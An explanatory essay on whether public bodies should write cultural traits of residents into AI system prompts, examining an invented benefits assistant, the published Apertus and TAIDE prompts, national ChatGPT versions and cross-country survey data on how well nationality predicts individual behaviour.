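# Cultural stereotypes written into the system prompts of public-sector AI models

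## What it means to write local culture into a system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that an organisation gives to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, before any user writes to it. The instructions apply to every conversation, and users rarely see them. A tax office can use a system prompt to keep its chatbot on the subject of tax. It can also use one to describe the public, such as how people in the country write dates, which office deals with their claims, what they value and how they tend to behave.

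Descriptions of values and behaviour are the contentious part. A public body that writes them as a fixed list (a trait list) may give the model local knowledge it lacks. It may also give the model a stereotype, or a picture of the population that leaves out residents who differ from the majority.

### Who writes the instructions, and who sees them

Three parties normally write text that reaches the model: the developer that trained it, the deployer that puts it into service, such as a town council, and the user who types the question. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) says their instructions take precedence in that order, and gives the example of a cookery assistant. The developer has told the model to be a helpful assistant, the deployer has told it to provide healthy recipes, and a user who asks only what to cook gets something healthy.

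OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, ranks instructions in five levels. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. System messages, which only OpenAI can write, come second, followed by developer messages from whoever builds an application on the model, and then messages from users. Guidelines come last, and even a hint in the conversation can override them. A council that builds a benefits assistant on one of these models writes at the third level, so OpenAI would call its text a developer message, though researchers commonly call it a system prompt. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026 and listed no change to the ranking in its *Model Release Notes*.

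Public bodies often buy AI models through a reseller or software integrator, which may add system prompts of its own. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a White House budget office memorandum, Vought (2025) tells US federal agencies that they may ask these vendors to disclose the system prompts they have added.

*Position is Power* (Neumann and colleagues) points out that most parties that contribute instructions to a model can read only their own, and that possibly nobody can know everything that shapes a reply. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) audited the prompts of 88 commercial products and found that roughly 40% had at least one instruction that works against the user's interests. There are legitimate reasons for secrecy, since disclosure can make a prompt easier to attack and copy. But *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann,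 Pi and Singh, 2026) surveyed 109 people and found that 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts. Biased worldviews ranked first among the general risks respondents saw. The same researchers sorted the contents of 1,309 prompts into seven topics, and their definition of one topic includes "cultural considerations" alongside objectivity and privacy.

Models are trained to give the system prompt precedence over user instructions, but they do so unevenly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports that, when the two conflicted, some of the eight models tested favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others were unaffected by where the instruction appeared. The conflicts concerned formatting, wording and style, which a program can check, so the result may not apply to conflicts about how to treat a person. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026)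 reviewed 287 papers on what system prompts can achieve and found contradictory claims. Some researchers report that a prompt adapts a model well to a new setting, while others find that models lose track of instructions in long contexts or that an assigned role barely affects the content of replies. An official who reads a prompt and assumes the model will follow it has what Neumann, Sargeant and Singh call a "false sense of control".

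A trait list may therefore have less effect than its author hoped, or more. The 2025 experiments in *Position is Power* produced more biased descriptions of groups when demographic information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

### Four lines for a benefits assistant

Suppose a town runs an assistant that answers questions about benefits, and the council has put four lines into its prompt:

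1. Write dates day first.
2. Housing claims go to the municipality.
3. Residents value consensus.
4. People here avoid saying no directly.

The town is invented. Each of the four lines in its prompt is a different kind of statement, and most of the argument about trait lists depends on distinguishing them.

Writing dates day first is a convention. Nobody has to believe anything about the residents to follow it, and a resident who prefers another order is briefly confused at worst. The rule that housing claims go to the municipality is an institutional fact. An official can look it up, and someone can correct the line in the prompt if the law changes. Neither line describes what anyone is like, though both can be wrong or out of date.

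"Residents value consensus" is a value claim, and much harder to check because it doesn't specify what they value consensus over. A survey might show that residents rank agreement above speed in council decisions and still leave open whether a tenant in arrears wants a compromise or a ruling.

"People here avoid saying no directly" is a behavioural generalisation that one could in principle test by recording conversations and counting indirect refusals. But the prompt gives no figure, so the line would pass as true in a town where nine in ten residents hedge their refusals, and perhaps also in one where six in ten do.

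The lines on dates and housing specify what the assistant should write, while the lines on consensus and refusal only describe people and leave the model to infer what to do. This may be the more important difference. From "people here avoid saying no directly", the model might infer that it should soften its own refusals, which is a matter of tone. It might equally infer that it should treat a resident's hesitation as a refusal. Then a man who answers the offer of an appointment with "Tuesday could be difficult" loses the slot, when he meant only that he would have to find a babysitter.

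The council could have written an action instead of the premise: "when you turn down a claim, give the reason before the decision". Somebody would probably choose that wording because of a belief about residents, so the line between a convention and a generalisation is not entirely clear. But an instruction to give reasons first gives the model no basis for guessing what a resident meant.

Neumann and colleagues, in *Position is Power*, also separate prompts that give the model a role ("You are a concerned mother") from prompts that describe its audience ("The user is a concerned mother"), and they regard audience descriptions as understudied. The lines on consensus and refusal describe an audience, with the added difficulty that they describe all of it at once and contain no information about the particular person writing.

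### Seven terms

The terms for the possible problems sound alike, and researchers do not all use them the same way. The examples below continue to use the benefits assistant.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | A belief that ties a trait to a group and that people apply to its individual members | A clerk sees a local surname and expects an evasive answer |
| Generic sentence | A generalisation with no number attached | "People here avoid saying no directly" |
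| Essentialism | The belief that members of a group share a deep, fixed nature that explains what they do | "She didn't refuse because people here are like that", when she feared losing her benefit |
| Caricature | Output that exaggerates the features that set a group apart | Asked to draft a resident's refusal of a flat, the assistant writes four paragraphs of apology and no refusal |
| Flattening | Output that varies less within a group than the group's members do | A hundred drafts for a hundred residents all come out equally tactful |
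| Compression | A model's understatement of the average differences between societies | The model rates two countries as almost equally direct, while surveys put them far apart |
| Erasure | The disappearance of a minority's practices from what a system says or assumes | Asked about help with funeral costs, the assistant describes only the majority's rites |

A person's directness can be described as the average for their society plus their own distance from that average. A model that imitates people from many societies can get either part wrong. Compression means that the model's averages for different societies are closer together than the real ones. Caricature means that the model puts one society's average further from the rest than it really is. Flattening means that the model makes individual distances from the average too small, so that everybody in a society answers alike. Compression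 and flattening can easily occur together, since a model may make countries look too similar and the people within each country look even more similar.

A trait list changes *m* but contains nothing about *e*. The line about saying no shifts the average the model assumes for the town, which may correct a compressed average or go too far and produce a caricature.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) instead defines flattening as a narrow representation of a culture, and treats stereotyping as the special case in which the narrow set of descriptors is stereotypical. The paper measures flattening by vocabulary. A country scores high when words distinctive to it make up a large share of what a system adds to a request and appear across unrelated subjects.

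### Entrenching and erasing

Entrenching a stereotype and erasing a minority are different failures. Suppose 70 of every 100 residents hedge their refusals and 30 say no plainly, and most of the 30 belong to a community that settled in the town a generation ago.

With the current prompt, stereotyping and erasure can occur together. The assistant treats hedging as the norm for residents, so it may interpret a plain "no" from one of the 30 as anger. If the council adds a fifth line, "Newer residents are blunt," the prompt acknowledges the minority but now contains two stereotypes instead of one. If the council instead deletes every line about character, the stereotypes are gone from the prompt, but erasure could remain. When a family from the newer community asks about funeral costs, the assistant may still describe only the majority's rites, because it produces those by default.

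The consequences also differ in kind. Neumann and colleagues follow earlier work by Barocas and others in separating representational harm, where a system portrays a group in a stereotyped way, from allocative harm, where a group gets less of some resource. A patronising letter is an example of the first, and a lost appointment is an example of the second. Benefits offices routinely allocate resources, so a system used there can also cause allocative harm.

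### The case for telling the model

None of this shows that the council should leave the lines out, because an assistant without local instructions still has to adopt some tone, assume something about families and interpret a hesitant answer somehow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's defaults as the assistant's "best guess" where neither user nor developer has stated a preference. Such guesses contain assumptions, which researchers have measured by putting survey questions to models.

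Several commercial image generators rewrite a user's request before drawing it, and their web interfaces do not show the rewritten text. Urman and colleagues gave three such systems 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room", first with no country and then with each of 31 pairings of language and place. The rewrites for the United States were closest to the rewrites for no country, so the systems treated a request that named no country as something close to an American one. The requests without a country were in English, which could explain part of this, but the British, Australian and Indian requests were in English too.

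The same experiment is also evidence against trait lists. For non-Western countries, the rewriting step added the same few stereotypes to requests on unrelated subjects. The researchers then gave original and rewritten requests for four English-speaking contexts to two image models that have no rewriting step, and traced stereotyping in the pictures to the rewritten text. A model wrote those additions, and officials who know their town might well write better ones. But the experiment shows that text hidden from users can introduce stereotypes by itself.

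According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), governments want AI adapted to their countries, not just translated. The company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula. Few countries can train a leading model themselves. A system prompt costs far less, an official can read it without knowing how to program, and correcting it takes minutes. Neumann and colleagues repeatedly found these advantages in the literature they reviewed, along with the warning that a readable prompt does not make a model's behaviour predictable.

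OpenAI allows localisation in its own consumer products to affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts. This commitment does not bind a council that builds its own application, but it is a useful test for the line about saying no. Under that test, softening a refusal is acceptable, but recording a resident's "could be difficult" as a no is not, because it changes what the office believes the resident said.

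The line may be right. If most people do say "that could be difficult" when they mean no, an assistant that takes the words literally will book appointments that nobody keeps. Leaving the line out would then fail many of the 70 people who speak this way, though including it would fail some of the 30 who don't. Nobody can work out from the wording how large each loss is.

### What direct evidence would look like

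Measuring the effects of a trait list would require running the service with and without it. A council could first ask residents how they prefer to give and receive a refusal, then randomly assign them to one version or the other. Both versions should keep the lines on dates and housing, so that the benefits of ordinary facts aren't attributed to the trait list. The average effect would matter less than how much the list helps residents who fit the description, how much it harms those who don't, and whether a resident who says "I meant yes" can get the assistant to drop the assumption. Missed appointments and wrongly closed claims would be better measures than satisfaction, since people cannot easily complain about an instruction they have never seen. Entrenchment of the stereotypes would take longer to detect. The council would need to ask residents and staff some months later how alike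 they think the people of the town are.

No published study appears to have tested cultural descriptions in the system prompt of a live public service, so the available evidence is indirect. Published prompts show what institutions wrote, but not what effect it had. Population surveys can show how well a person's country predicts their behaviour, but they do not involve chatbots. Experiments on models measure replies that no claimant has had to act on, while experiments on people test how generalisations affect readers, usually outside any public service. Medicine, social work and the courts have used lists of cultural traits with real clients, but the professionals using them could look at the person in front of them and set the list aside.

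## Published prompts: what public institutions have actually written

The fullest real counterpart to the invented council's four lines is the system prompt for Apertus, an open language model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and other Swiss universities built as the Swiss AI Initiative. The model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), includes the prompt, which the developers recommend to anyone who runs the model as a general chatbot. The developers of TAIDE, a language model funded by the Taiwanese state, suggested a one-sentence prompt.

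Neither text contains a behavioural generalisation like "people here avoid saying no directly", but the Swiss developers ask the model for a set of national values, and the Taiwanese developers ask for a national standpoint.

### The Swiss prompt

The 2026 prompt for version 1.5 of Apertus comes with the copy of the model distributed by LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. Most of its 55 bulleted or numbered lines would suit a chatbot in any country, such as those directing the model to admit uncertainty, refuse to help with violence, and send people with legal questions to a professional. Four lines under the heading "Swiss Context" direct the model to "emphasize consensus-building and federalist principles", respect the country's linguistic and cultural diversity, keep to Swiss constitutional values and democratic traditions, and support local as well as international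 perspectives. Four more lines on style require Swiss forms of German, French and Italian, and rule out the letter ß, which Swiss writers replace with ss.

Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, the developers mostly updated facts about the model. Its knowledge cutoff moved from March 2024 to April 2026, and it now accepts images and audio. The four "Swiss Context" lines did not change. The style rules had already expanded before version 1.5 came out. The technical report has a rule only for German, while the prompt that LM Studio distributes with the original model already includes the rules for French and Italian. Romansh, the fourth national language, is listed among the model's abilities but has no style rule in any of the three texts.

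The style rules are conventions, like the council's instruction on dates. A person in Hamburg who writes to Apertus in German will also get "ss" instead of "ß", which does little harm.

The "Swiss Context" lines contain almost no facts about institutions. They include a reminder that regulations vary by jurisdiction, but no information about which office handles what or which matters a canton decides. This is a little surprising, since missing local knowledge is the best reason to write such a prompt, and Apertus has gaps in that knowledge. On SwitzerlandQA, a test of Swiss regional knowledge built by the developers, the larger Apertus chat model scored 67.2%, while Llama 3.3, a model of the same size from the American company Meta, scored 74.3%. The prompt could hardly close that gap, because it gives the model no information about Switzerland that would help it answer a question.

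The published prompts contain values. The Swiss developers' "Emphasize consensus-building" resembles the council's "Residents value consensus", but the Swiss line is an instruction, while the council's is a premise about people. The model still has to decide when the instruction applies. If a tenant asks how to recover a deposit from a former landlord, the assistant could suggest a friendly conversation first, or it could explain the claim and the deadline. An instruction to emphasise consensus favours the conversation, even for a tenant who has already tried talking to the landlord three times.

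The prompt's "Democratic Principles" section has the same character, though it doesn't mention Switzerland. It says the model should prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes and gradual progress to abrupt change, and should present information neutrally. These instructions can conflict, because a preference for gradual change is a political position. If a user asks for the cases for and against abolishing a tax immediately, the model might make the case against it more strongly.

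The line on diversity, by contrast, discourages the model from treating the Swiss as one people with one set of habits. It is the closest the prompt comes to a safeguard against erasure. But it names no minority or practice, so it gives the assistant no information about, for example, minority funeral rites.

### Where the Swiss values came from

The prompt summarises the Swiss AI Charter, a longer document with eleven articles. According to *Apertus*, the developers drew the charter from constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. Under one clause, which bears directly on trait lists, responses should not reproduce or reinforce inaccurate or harmful stereotypes about individuals or groups. The recommended prompt keeps the same article's provisions on refusing harmful requests and protecting vulnerable people but omits the stereotype clause,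 as does the 2026 version. The prompt also reduces a clause against privileging one culture over another to a general call for cultural sensitivity.

To check the charter, the developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents recruited through the online panel Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zurich. They included only the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. Respondents read each article in full and rated how far chatbots should follow it. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% were in favour. For the article on collective decision-making, which contains the clauses on consensus and gradual change, the figure was 94.9%.

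The survey can't support the developers' conclusion that the charter captures shared Swiss values. Respondents judged how a chatbot should behave, which isn't evidence of how they or their neighbours behave. The article on collective decision-making has eight clauses, which people had to accept or reject in a single answer. Nobody outside Switzerland took part, so the values may not be particularly Swiss either; Austrians would probably also want clear and accurate replies. In a second task, respondents ranked the articles by importance, putting knowledge and reasoning far ahead of everything else and collective decision-making towards the bottom. Consensus is nonetheless the first thing the model is given under "Swiss Context".

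Deleting those lines would not remove the charter's values from Apertus, because the developers also used the charter in training. For controversial subjects, they gave the full text to another language model, Qwen3-32B, and had it score candidate answers from 1 to 9 by how well they followed the charter's principles. They then trained Apertus to favour the higher-scoring answers. Comparing Apertus with and without the "Swiss Context" lines would therefore measure only what those lines add to the effect of training.

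It is also uncertain how many people use Apertus with this prompt. Swisscom (2025), the Swiss telecommunications company, described itself as among the first to deploy the model. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* reports that Current AI, an international partnership that wants to build a public alternative to commercial AI, uses Apertus in an experimental chatbot called Alpha Chat. The software developer Lavrovsky copied the recommended 2025 text, including "Swiss Context", into an application, so the wording has been used outside the technical report. But every deployer can rewrite it, and the model's developers advise adapting the instructions to the task. None of the known users is a public office that handles residents' own cases.

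### Taiwan's one sentence

Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council started the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) in April 2023. AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted* describes early uses in language learning, searches for farming knowledge and customer service at banks. Taiwan Panorama (2026) adds healthcare. TAIDE is therefore closer than Apertus to services where a wrong assumption about a user could matter.

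The developers' documentation for the April 2024 model offers the suggested prompt as an example of what a system prompt might contain. A third party reproduced this documentation in *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1-GGUF*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In translation, the prompt describes an assistant named TAIDE that comes from Taiwan, is happy to help users from the standpoint of a Taiwanese person, and answers in Traditional Chinese.

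Using Traditional Chinese is a convention, since it is the standard script in Taiwan. The Taiwanese standpoint is harder to classify, because the Chinese word, *lichang*, can mean a point of view or a position in a dispute. If a user asks when the school year starts, answering from a Taiwanese standpoint means giving the date for Taiwan, which is useful. If the user asks whether Taiwan should seek closer ties with China, the instruction presupposes a Taiwanese answer, but Taiwanese people disagree about that.

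The sentence attributes no trait to anyone, which makes it harder to challenge than a list of traits. An official who reads "people here avoid saying no directly" can object to it or ask for the evidence. Nobody can read the traits that "a Taiwanese standpoint" calls up, because the model fills them in from its training. According to the same documentation, the training data included court judgments, thirty years of agency news, the gazette of the legislature, an idiom dictionary and local tourism websites. It also included 128,000 practice exchanges that the team's own models generated, some of them on "Taiwanese values". The team tested the trained model on 500 writing, summarising and translation tasks, but scores on these cannot show whether the words about a standpoint have any effect.

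TAIDE's list of models includes newer versions from June 2025, August 2025 and February 2026, and the 2024 sentence may no longer accompany them. According to an unofficial copy of TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline*, the developers put more of the local material into training the most recent version, to improve its grasp of Taiwanese culture, geography, history and "social nuances" and make its Chinese sound less like a translation. This may well work better than a sentence in a prompt, though an official cannot correct it in minutes.

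Sorted by the four kinds of line in the benefits example, the two prompts contain the following:

| Kind of line | Apertus (2025 and 2026) | TAIDE (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Swiss spelling and style | Traditional Chinese |
| Institutional fact | A reminder that regulations vary by jurisdiction | None |
| Value claim | Consensus, federalism, diversity and gradual change, all worded as instructions | A Taiwanese standpoint, with no content given |
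| Behavioural generalisation | None | None |

### National versions of ChatGPT

A government that adapts a commercial model depends on what the owner permits. In its localisation policy of February 2026, OpenAI accepts that AI should reflect local "cultural norms and values" as well as local laws, languages and accents. It forbids uses such as persecution, mass surveillance, targeted exclusion and manipulation in every deployment, including those for governments. Other limits apply only to OpenAI's own consumer products. These include a rule that localisation may change tone but not the substance or balance of facts, and a promise to tell users, in the reply itself, when the law has required an omission, what type of information is missing and why.

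A system prompt could include a belief about national manners without breaking these rules. If a national version of ChatGPT contained the council's line about avoiding "no", the line would break none of the universal prohibitions, and the softer wording it produced would be a permitted change of tone. Users would see no notice, because no law had required an omission. OpenAI promises users transparency about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but it is debatable whether a sentence about how a nation talks is an important rule.

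The Estonian school pilot is a milder case. OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to give ChatGPT Edu to all students and teachers in Estonian secondary schools, starting with the 10th and 11th grades, for study help, feedback and lesson planning. The localised pilot that the company described a year later covers "pedagogical approaches" as well as curricula. A curriculum is close to an institutional fact, since anyone can look up what Estonian tenth-graders study, but a pedagogical approach is closer to a value and could include a view of how Estonian pupils learn. OpenAI published the instructions in neither announcement, so they can't be sorted into facts and values here.

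The version for the United Arab Emirates would go further if it were built as reported. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with the technology company G42 on a ChatGPT for the Emirati government that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict content. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The parties were still settling the details in February 2026. OpenAI planned to make the changes through further training, so the system prompt might not show them.

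That report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's policy. The policy's rule on the balance of facts covers OpenAI's own consumer products, so it may not apply to a version for government use, even though a chatbot that follows a government's political line would seem to alter that balance. Emirati consumers would keep the global ChatGPT, with notices where local law blocks an answer. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law. This would still be erasure, although the user would know that something was missing.

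### Singapore's simulated citizens

Officials can also use descriptions of the public to test an announcement before they publish it. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, has built an application for this called Echo, which it describes in *Before It Goes Public* (September 2026). An officer pastes in a draft, and a set of AI personas respond as different types of Singaporeans might. The developers based the personas on transcripts of real focus groups so that the replies would trace back to opinions Singaporeans have expressed rather than "stereotypes the model invented".

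In the published example, the team tried a sample budget announcement about a $2 billion addition to a scheme that helps employers raise low wages. The small-business owner persona objected to the cost, the regulatory burden and the effect on staffing, as employers had in earlier focus groups. The "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change structurally once the three years of support ended. Clearer wording could answer part of the owner's complaint, but the intellectual's question concerns the policy itself. The team suggests that officers may need to explain such points, escalate them or test them with real people.

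Echo is safer than the council's prompt for two reasons. It uses several personas who disagree, while the council's line describes one average resident. Its output also goes to an official revising a text, so a mistaken persona wastes some editing time but doesn't make anyone lose an appointment. GovTech Singapore insists that the personas produce "hypotheses, not conclusions", and that they are meant to improve focus groups, not reduce their number.

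The transcripts do not remove the problem of stereotypes. Somebody chose whom to invite to the focus groups, and somebody grouped certain participants into a "critical intellectual" persona. A persona can repeat only views that came up in the focus groups, and it may attribute the same worries to every small-business owner. An officer in a hurry could also treat a simulated reaction as a finding. GovTech Singapore warns against this, but a focus group can take months, which is why the tool exists and why an officer might stop at the simulation.

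### What the published record leaves open

None of the texts from Switzerland and Taiwan tells a model that local people behave in a certain way, but this is weak evidence that public bodies avoid such lines. Both projects publish their models for others to use, and their developers knew that strangers would read the prompts. An agency that writes a prompt for its own chatbot has no outside readers unless a disclosure rule or an audit exposes the prompt, so it may write more freely. The two published prompts are also general. A belief about how residents refuse an offer is of little use to a chatbot that answers questions on every subject, but much more useful to one that books appointments. If trait lists exist, they are probably in the specialised prompts of health services, police forces, migration offices and farm advisers. How often they occur there is unknown, and the prompts that Neumann,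 Pi and Singh sorted provide no count because the topic that includes culture is too broad.

Even basic information about a government chatbot can be hard to obtain. In early 2026 the US government's nutrition website, realfood.gov, directed visitors to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported that it was unclear whether or how Grok had been prepared for government use, and whether visitors should treat its replies as official recommendations. After the outlet sent questions, the site stopped mentioning Grok by name. America.gov, the US government's new chatbot, began refusing some users' questions about the 2020 election within a day of answering them. Experts told Lotz (*Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, 2026) that nobody could say whether instructions, chance or stored replies were responsible without knowing the chatbot's configuration.

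A recommended prompt can also differ from the one in use. The Apertus texts differ in a small way, since the technical report leaves out the rules for French and Italian. A deployer could just as easily add a sentence about how the Swiss handle disagreement. To find out whether deployers add such sentences, a researcher would need the prompts that agencies run, with their dates, from a sample that the agencies had not chosen.

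## Population surveys: how much a person's country says about their behaviour

The council's line "People here avoid saying no directly" helps an assistant only if living in the town predicts how someone refuses. International surveys have asked hundreds of thousands of people about their values, personalities and customs, and they show that a person's country predicts some things much better than others. It is a fairly good guide to whether someone prays, but a poor one to whether they are sociable.

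### How the variation divides

As before, a person's score *x* for a trait such as directness is their country's average, *m*, plus their own distance from it, *e*. The distances within each country cancel out to zero, so the variances (the average squared distances from the mean) add up:

variance of *x* = variance of *m* + variance of *e*

The share of the variation that lies between countries is then:

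share = variance of *m* ÷ (variance of *m* + variance of *e*)

A share of 0 means that all countries have the same average. A share of 1 means that everybody within a country gives the same answer, so all the differences are between countries. Researchers report the share as eta-squared or as an intraclass correlation, two estimates that are usually close.

Suppose 10% of the total variance in scores is between countries. If the total variance is 1, the variance within countries is 0.9 and the standard deviation between countries is about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1). Two countries that are one such standard deviation above and below the world average have averages 0.63 apart. If one person is drawn at random from each, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.34 (the square root of 0.9 + 0.9). If scores follow a bell curve, the person from the higher country scores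 higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a between-country share of 2%, the figure is about 58%.

The benefit of giving an assistant the national average depends on what it would otherwise assume. When guessing the score of a resident of the higher country, an assistant that assumes the world average makes a typical error of 1.00, and the correct national average reduces this to 0.95. An assistant that assumes the lower country's average makes a typical error of 1.14, so the correct average removes about a sixth of it. A trait list should therefore help most where a model's default assumptions come from a very different society. Even then, most of the error remains because residents differ from one another.

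### Values, personality and customs

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter. They analysed three datasets, each with its own questionnaire. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and the other two were representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. Country explained on average only 2–12% of the variation between individuals, according to Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*.

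Conformity was the only kind of value that Fischer and Schwartz considered a good candidate for measuring culture as something a population shares. Schwartz's idea of conformity includes politeness, so the council's line about refusals may be better supported than most statements about values.

Personality differs even less between countries. *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017) compared 30 traits among 130,602 people in 22 countries and found that country explained about 2% of the variation. Everyone answered online and in English, which may have made the countries look more alike than they are.

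Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015) made the broadest comparison, in *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*. They asked students 281 questions from many research traditions and analysed the answers from 30 countries. The last column of the table shows what the calculation behind the 68% figure gives for their results.

| Subject of the questions | Average share between countries | Chance that a person from the higher country outscores one from the lower |
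|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7% | 65% |
| Values | 8% | 66% |
| Individualism and collectivism | 10% | 68% |
| Family values | 16% | 73% |
| Everyday customs and related beliefs | 22% | 77% |
| Religious practice and belief | 34% | 84% |

The customs in the table are things that people in a society commonly do but do not regard as a duty. One question asked whether mothers sleep with their children until well past the age of two, and country explained 30% of the variation in the answers. This is probably the best survey evidence for putting local information into a prompt, since norms about specific behaviour seem to differ between countries more than values do.

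However, the questions on customs began with "In this society", so the students were describing other people. If everyone in a country agrees that children generally live at home until they marry, country can explain a large share of the variation in answers even if a third of the children move out earlier. The wording can't fully explain the high shares, because six questions about how strictly a country enforces its norms had a similar opening, and country explained only 7% of the variation in those. The religious questions asked about the respondents themselves, and two of them had the highest shares in the survey, at 39%. These were also the only two that asked how often people did something, so concrete questions may reveal larger differences than vague ones.

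Saucier and colleagues also adjusted for some people's habit of choosing high or extreme ratings whatever the question. This reduced the share for religion from 34% to 26% and for customs from 22% to 18%, but left the ranking much the same. They also repeat a warning that squared measures like these make effects look smaller than they are, and that 10% is not a small effect. None of their questions was about refusing an offer. A survey of everyday norms in 90 societies, which researchers have since used to test language models, comes closer to that subject.

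Values may differ less between countries than customs do, because people can share a value and act on it differently. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, most of them students, to describe situations in which a given value mattered. The behaviours they described differed by country but also varied a great deal within each country. In a second study, 677 participants could match behaviours to the right values even when only people from another country had suggested those behaviours. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people in Turkey valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less.

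The council's line on consensus has the same weakness, even if a survey confirms it. A line about who usually lives with whom would give a housing assistant more information, but the assistant can also ask the applicant who lives at the address.

### Whether a country is the right unit

*Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's four value dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, discomfort with uncertainty, and a preference for competition over care, which he called masculinity. Only 16–21% of the variation in these values was between countries. Occupation, sorted into just seven categories, explained about half of the variation in acceptance of unequal power. It also explained more of the variation in individualism than country did, but less of the variation in masculinity (12.8% against 18.5%).

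Each data point behind these percentages was the average of a whole sample, such as a group of managers or students. Averaging removes most of the differences between people, so country probably explains well below 16–21% of the variation between individuals. Taras and colleagues cite a reanalysis of Hofstede's original data in which country explained 1–7% of the variation in answers to the questions about values.

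The paper concludes that many characteristics distinguish cultures better than geography does. Occupation is good evidence for this, but some of the others, such as economic freedom and corruption, are characteristics of countries, so the fact that they distinguish cultures well is hardly an argument against grouping people by country.

Michael Minkov and Hofstede defended the nation as a unit for studying culture in 2012. *National Culture and Africa Revisited* (Van Pinxteren, 2019) describes how they took survey averages for 299 regions in 28 countries and used a program to group regions with similar answers. If national culture meant little, regions of different countries should have been mixed together. Africa was a hard test because colonial powers drew many of its borders with little regard for language or culture. Yet 58 of the 64 regions in the seven African countries grouped with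 other regions of their own country.

Van Pinxteren objects that regional averages can hide cultural differences. If two ethnic groups are spread evenly across two regions, both regions have the same average, however different the groups are. Van Pinxteren therefore repeated the analysis with ethnic and language groups, using a survey from 2014 and 2015. Of 187 groups in 26 countries south of the Sahara, 67% clustered with others from their own country, compared with 91% of the regions in the earlier study. All three groups in Burkina Faso clustered together, while Zambia's four groups each fell into a different cluster.

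Even the 67% figure may overstate how much nationality matters, because the survey was mainly about democracy and governance, and people in the same country were judging the same government. Van Pinxteren also kept only questions whose answers were related to known cultural differences between countries, which would tend to favour national clusters.

Regions can cluster strongly by country even when country explains only a small share of the variation between individuals. In the example where 10% of the variation lies between countries, if each region's score is the average of 100 randomly chosen residents, averaging reduces the variance within countries from 0.9 to 0.009. The variance between countries stays at 0.1, so it now makes up about 92% of the variation between regional scores. Regions could then group almost perfectly by nation, while nationality would still be a weak predictor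 of any one person's score. Minkov and Hofstede have a good argument that national averages are real, but an assistant deals with one resident at a time.

### Many small differences

Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the whole cultural distance between populations instead of a few chosen values. Their index adapts a measure from genetics. As *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* explains, it compares how common cultural traits are in different groups with what one would expect if everybody learned from the same broad pool of people. For a single yes-or-no question, the genetic formula is:

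distance = variance of the groups' "yes" rates ÷ (*p* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the overall proportion who answer yes. The denominator is the total variance of a yes-or-no answer, so the distance is again the share of variation that lies between groups. If 70% of one country and 30% of an equally large one say yes, the distance is 0.16.

The index used answers from 170,247 people in 85 nations. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* applied it to international students on an American business course, whose home countries were at distances of 0.025 to 0.192 from the United States. On a single question, a distance of 0.025 would correspond to about 58% of people in one country and 42% in the other giving a particular answer, and 0.192 to about 72% and 28%. The index combines many questions, some with large gaps between countries and some with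 almost none.

Small differences add up across many answers. In the example with a 10% share, one answer identifies which of the two countries a person comes from about 63% of the time, while 25 unrelated answers would do so about 95% of the time. In *Machine Learning Culture*, Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025) trained programs to recognise a respondent's country from survey answers and used the results to reproduce earlier estimates of cultural distance from the United States and China.

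But a system prompt works in the opposite direction, giving the model a country from which to guess each answer. Knowing that the country differs from others in 24 further ways doesn't improve these guesses. Someone can correctly say that two cultures are very distinct and still have little basis for interpreting a resident's message that "Tuesday could be difficult".

The index can also compare groups within a country. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites a study of four herding peoples in Kenya, which found that groups cooperated less with each other the more their cultures differed. Many anthropologists would object to measuring culture with questionnaires at all.

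### When a minority differs from the average

A figure for a whole population can hide a large difference between the groups within it. Suppose 700 of a town's 1,000 residents (70%) hedge their refusals. In a minority group of 150 people, only 45 (30%) hedge. The other 655 who hedge are among the 850 residents in the majority, a rate of 77%.

The line "People here avoid saying no directly" then misdescribes 195 members of the majority (23%) and 105 members of the minority (70%). Someone from the minority is about three times as likely to be misdescribed, but complaints might not reveal this pattern because most of the people misdescribed belong to the majority.

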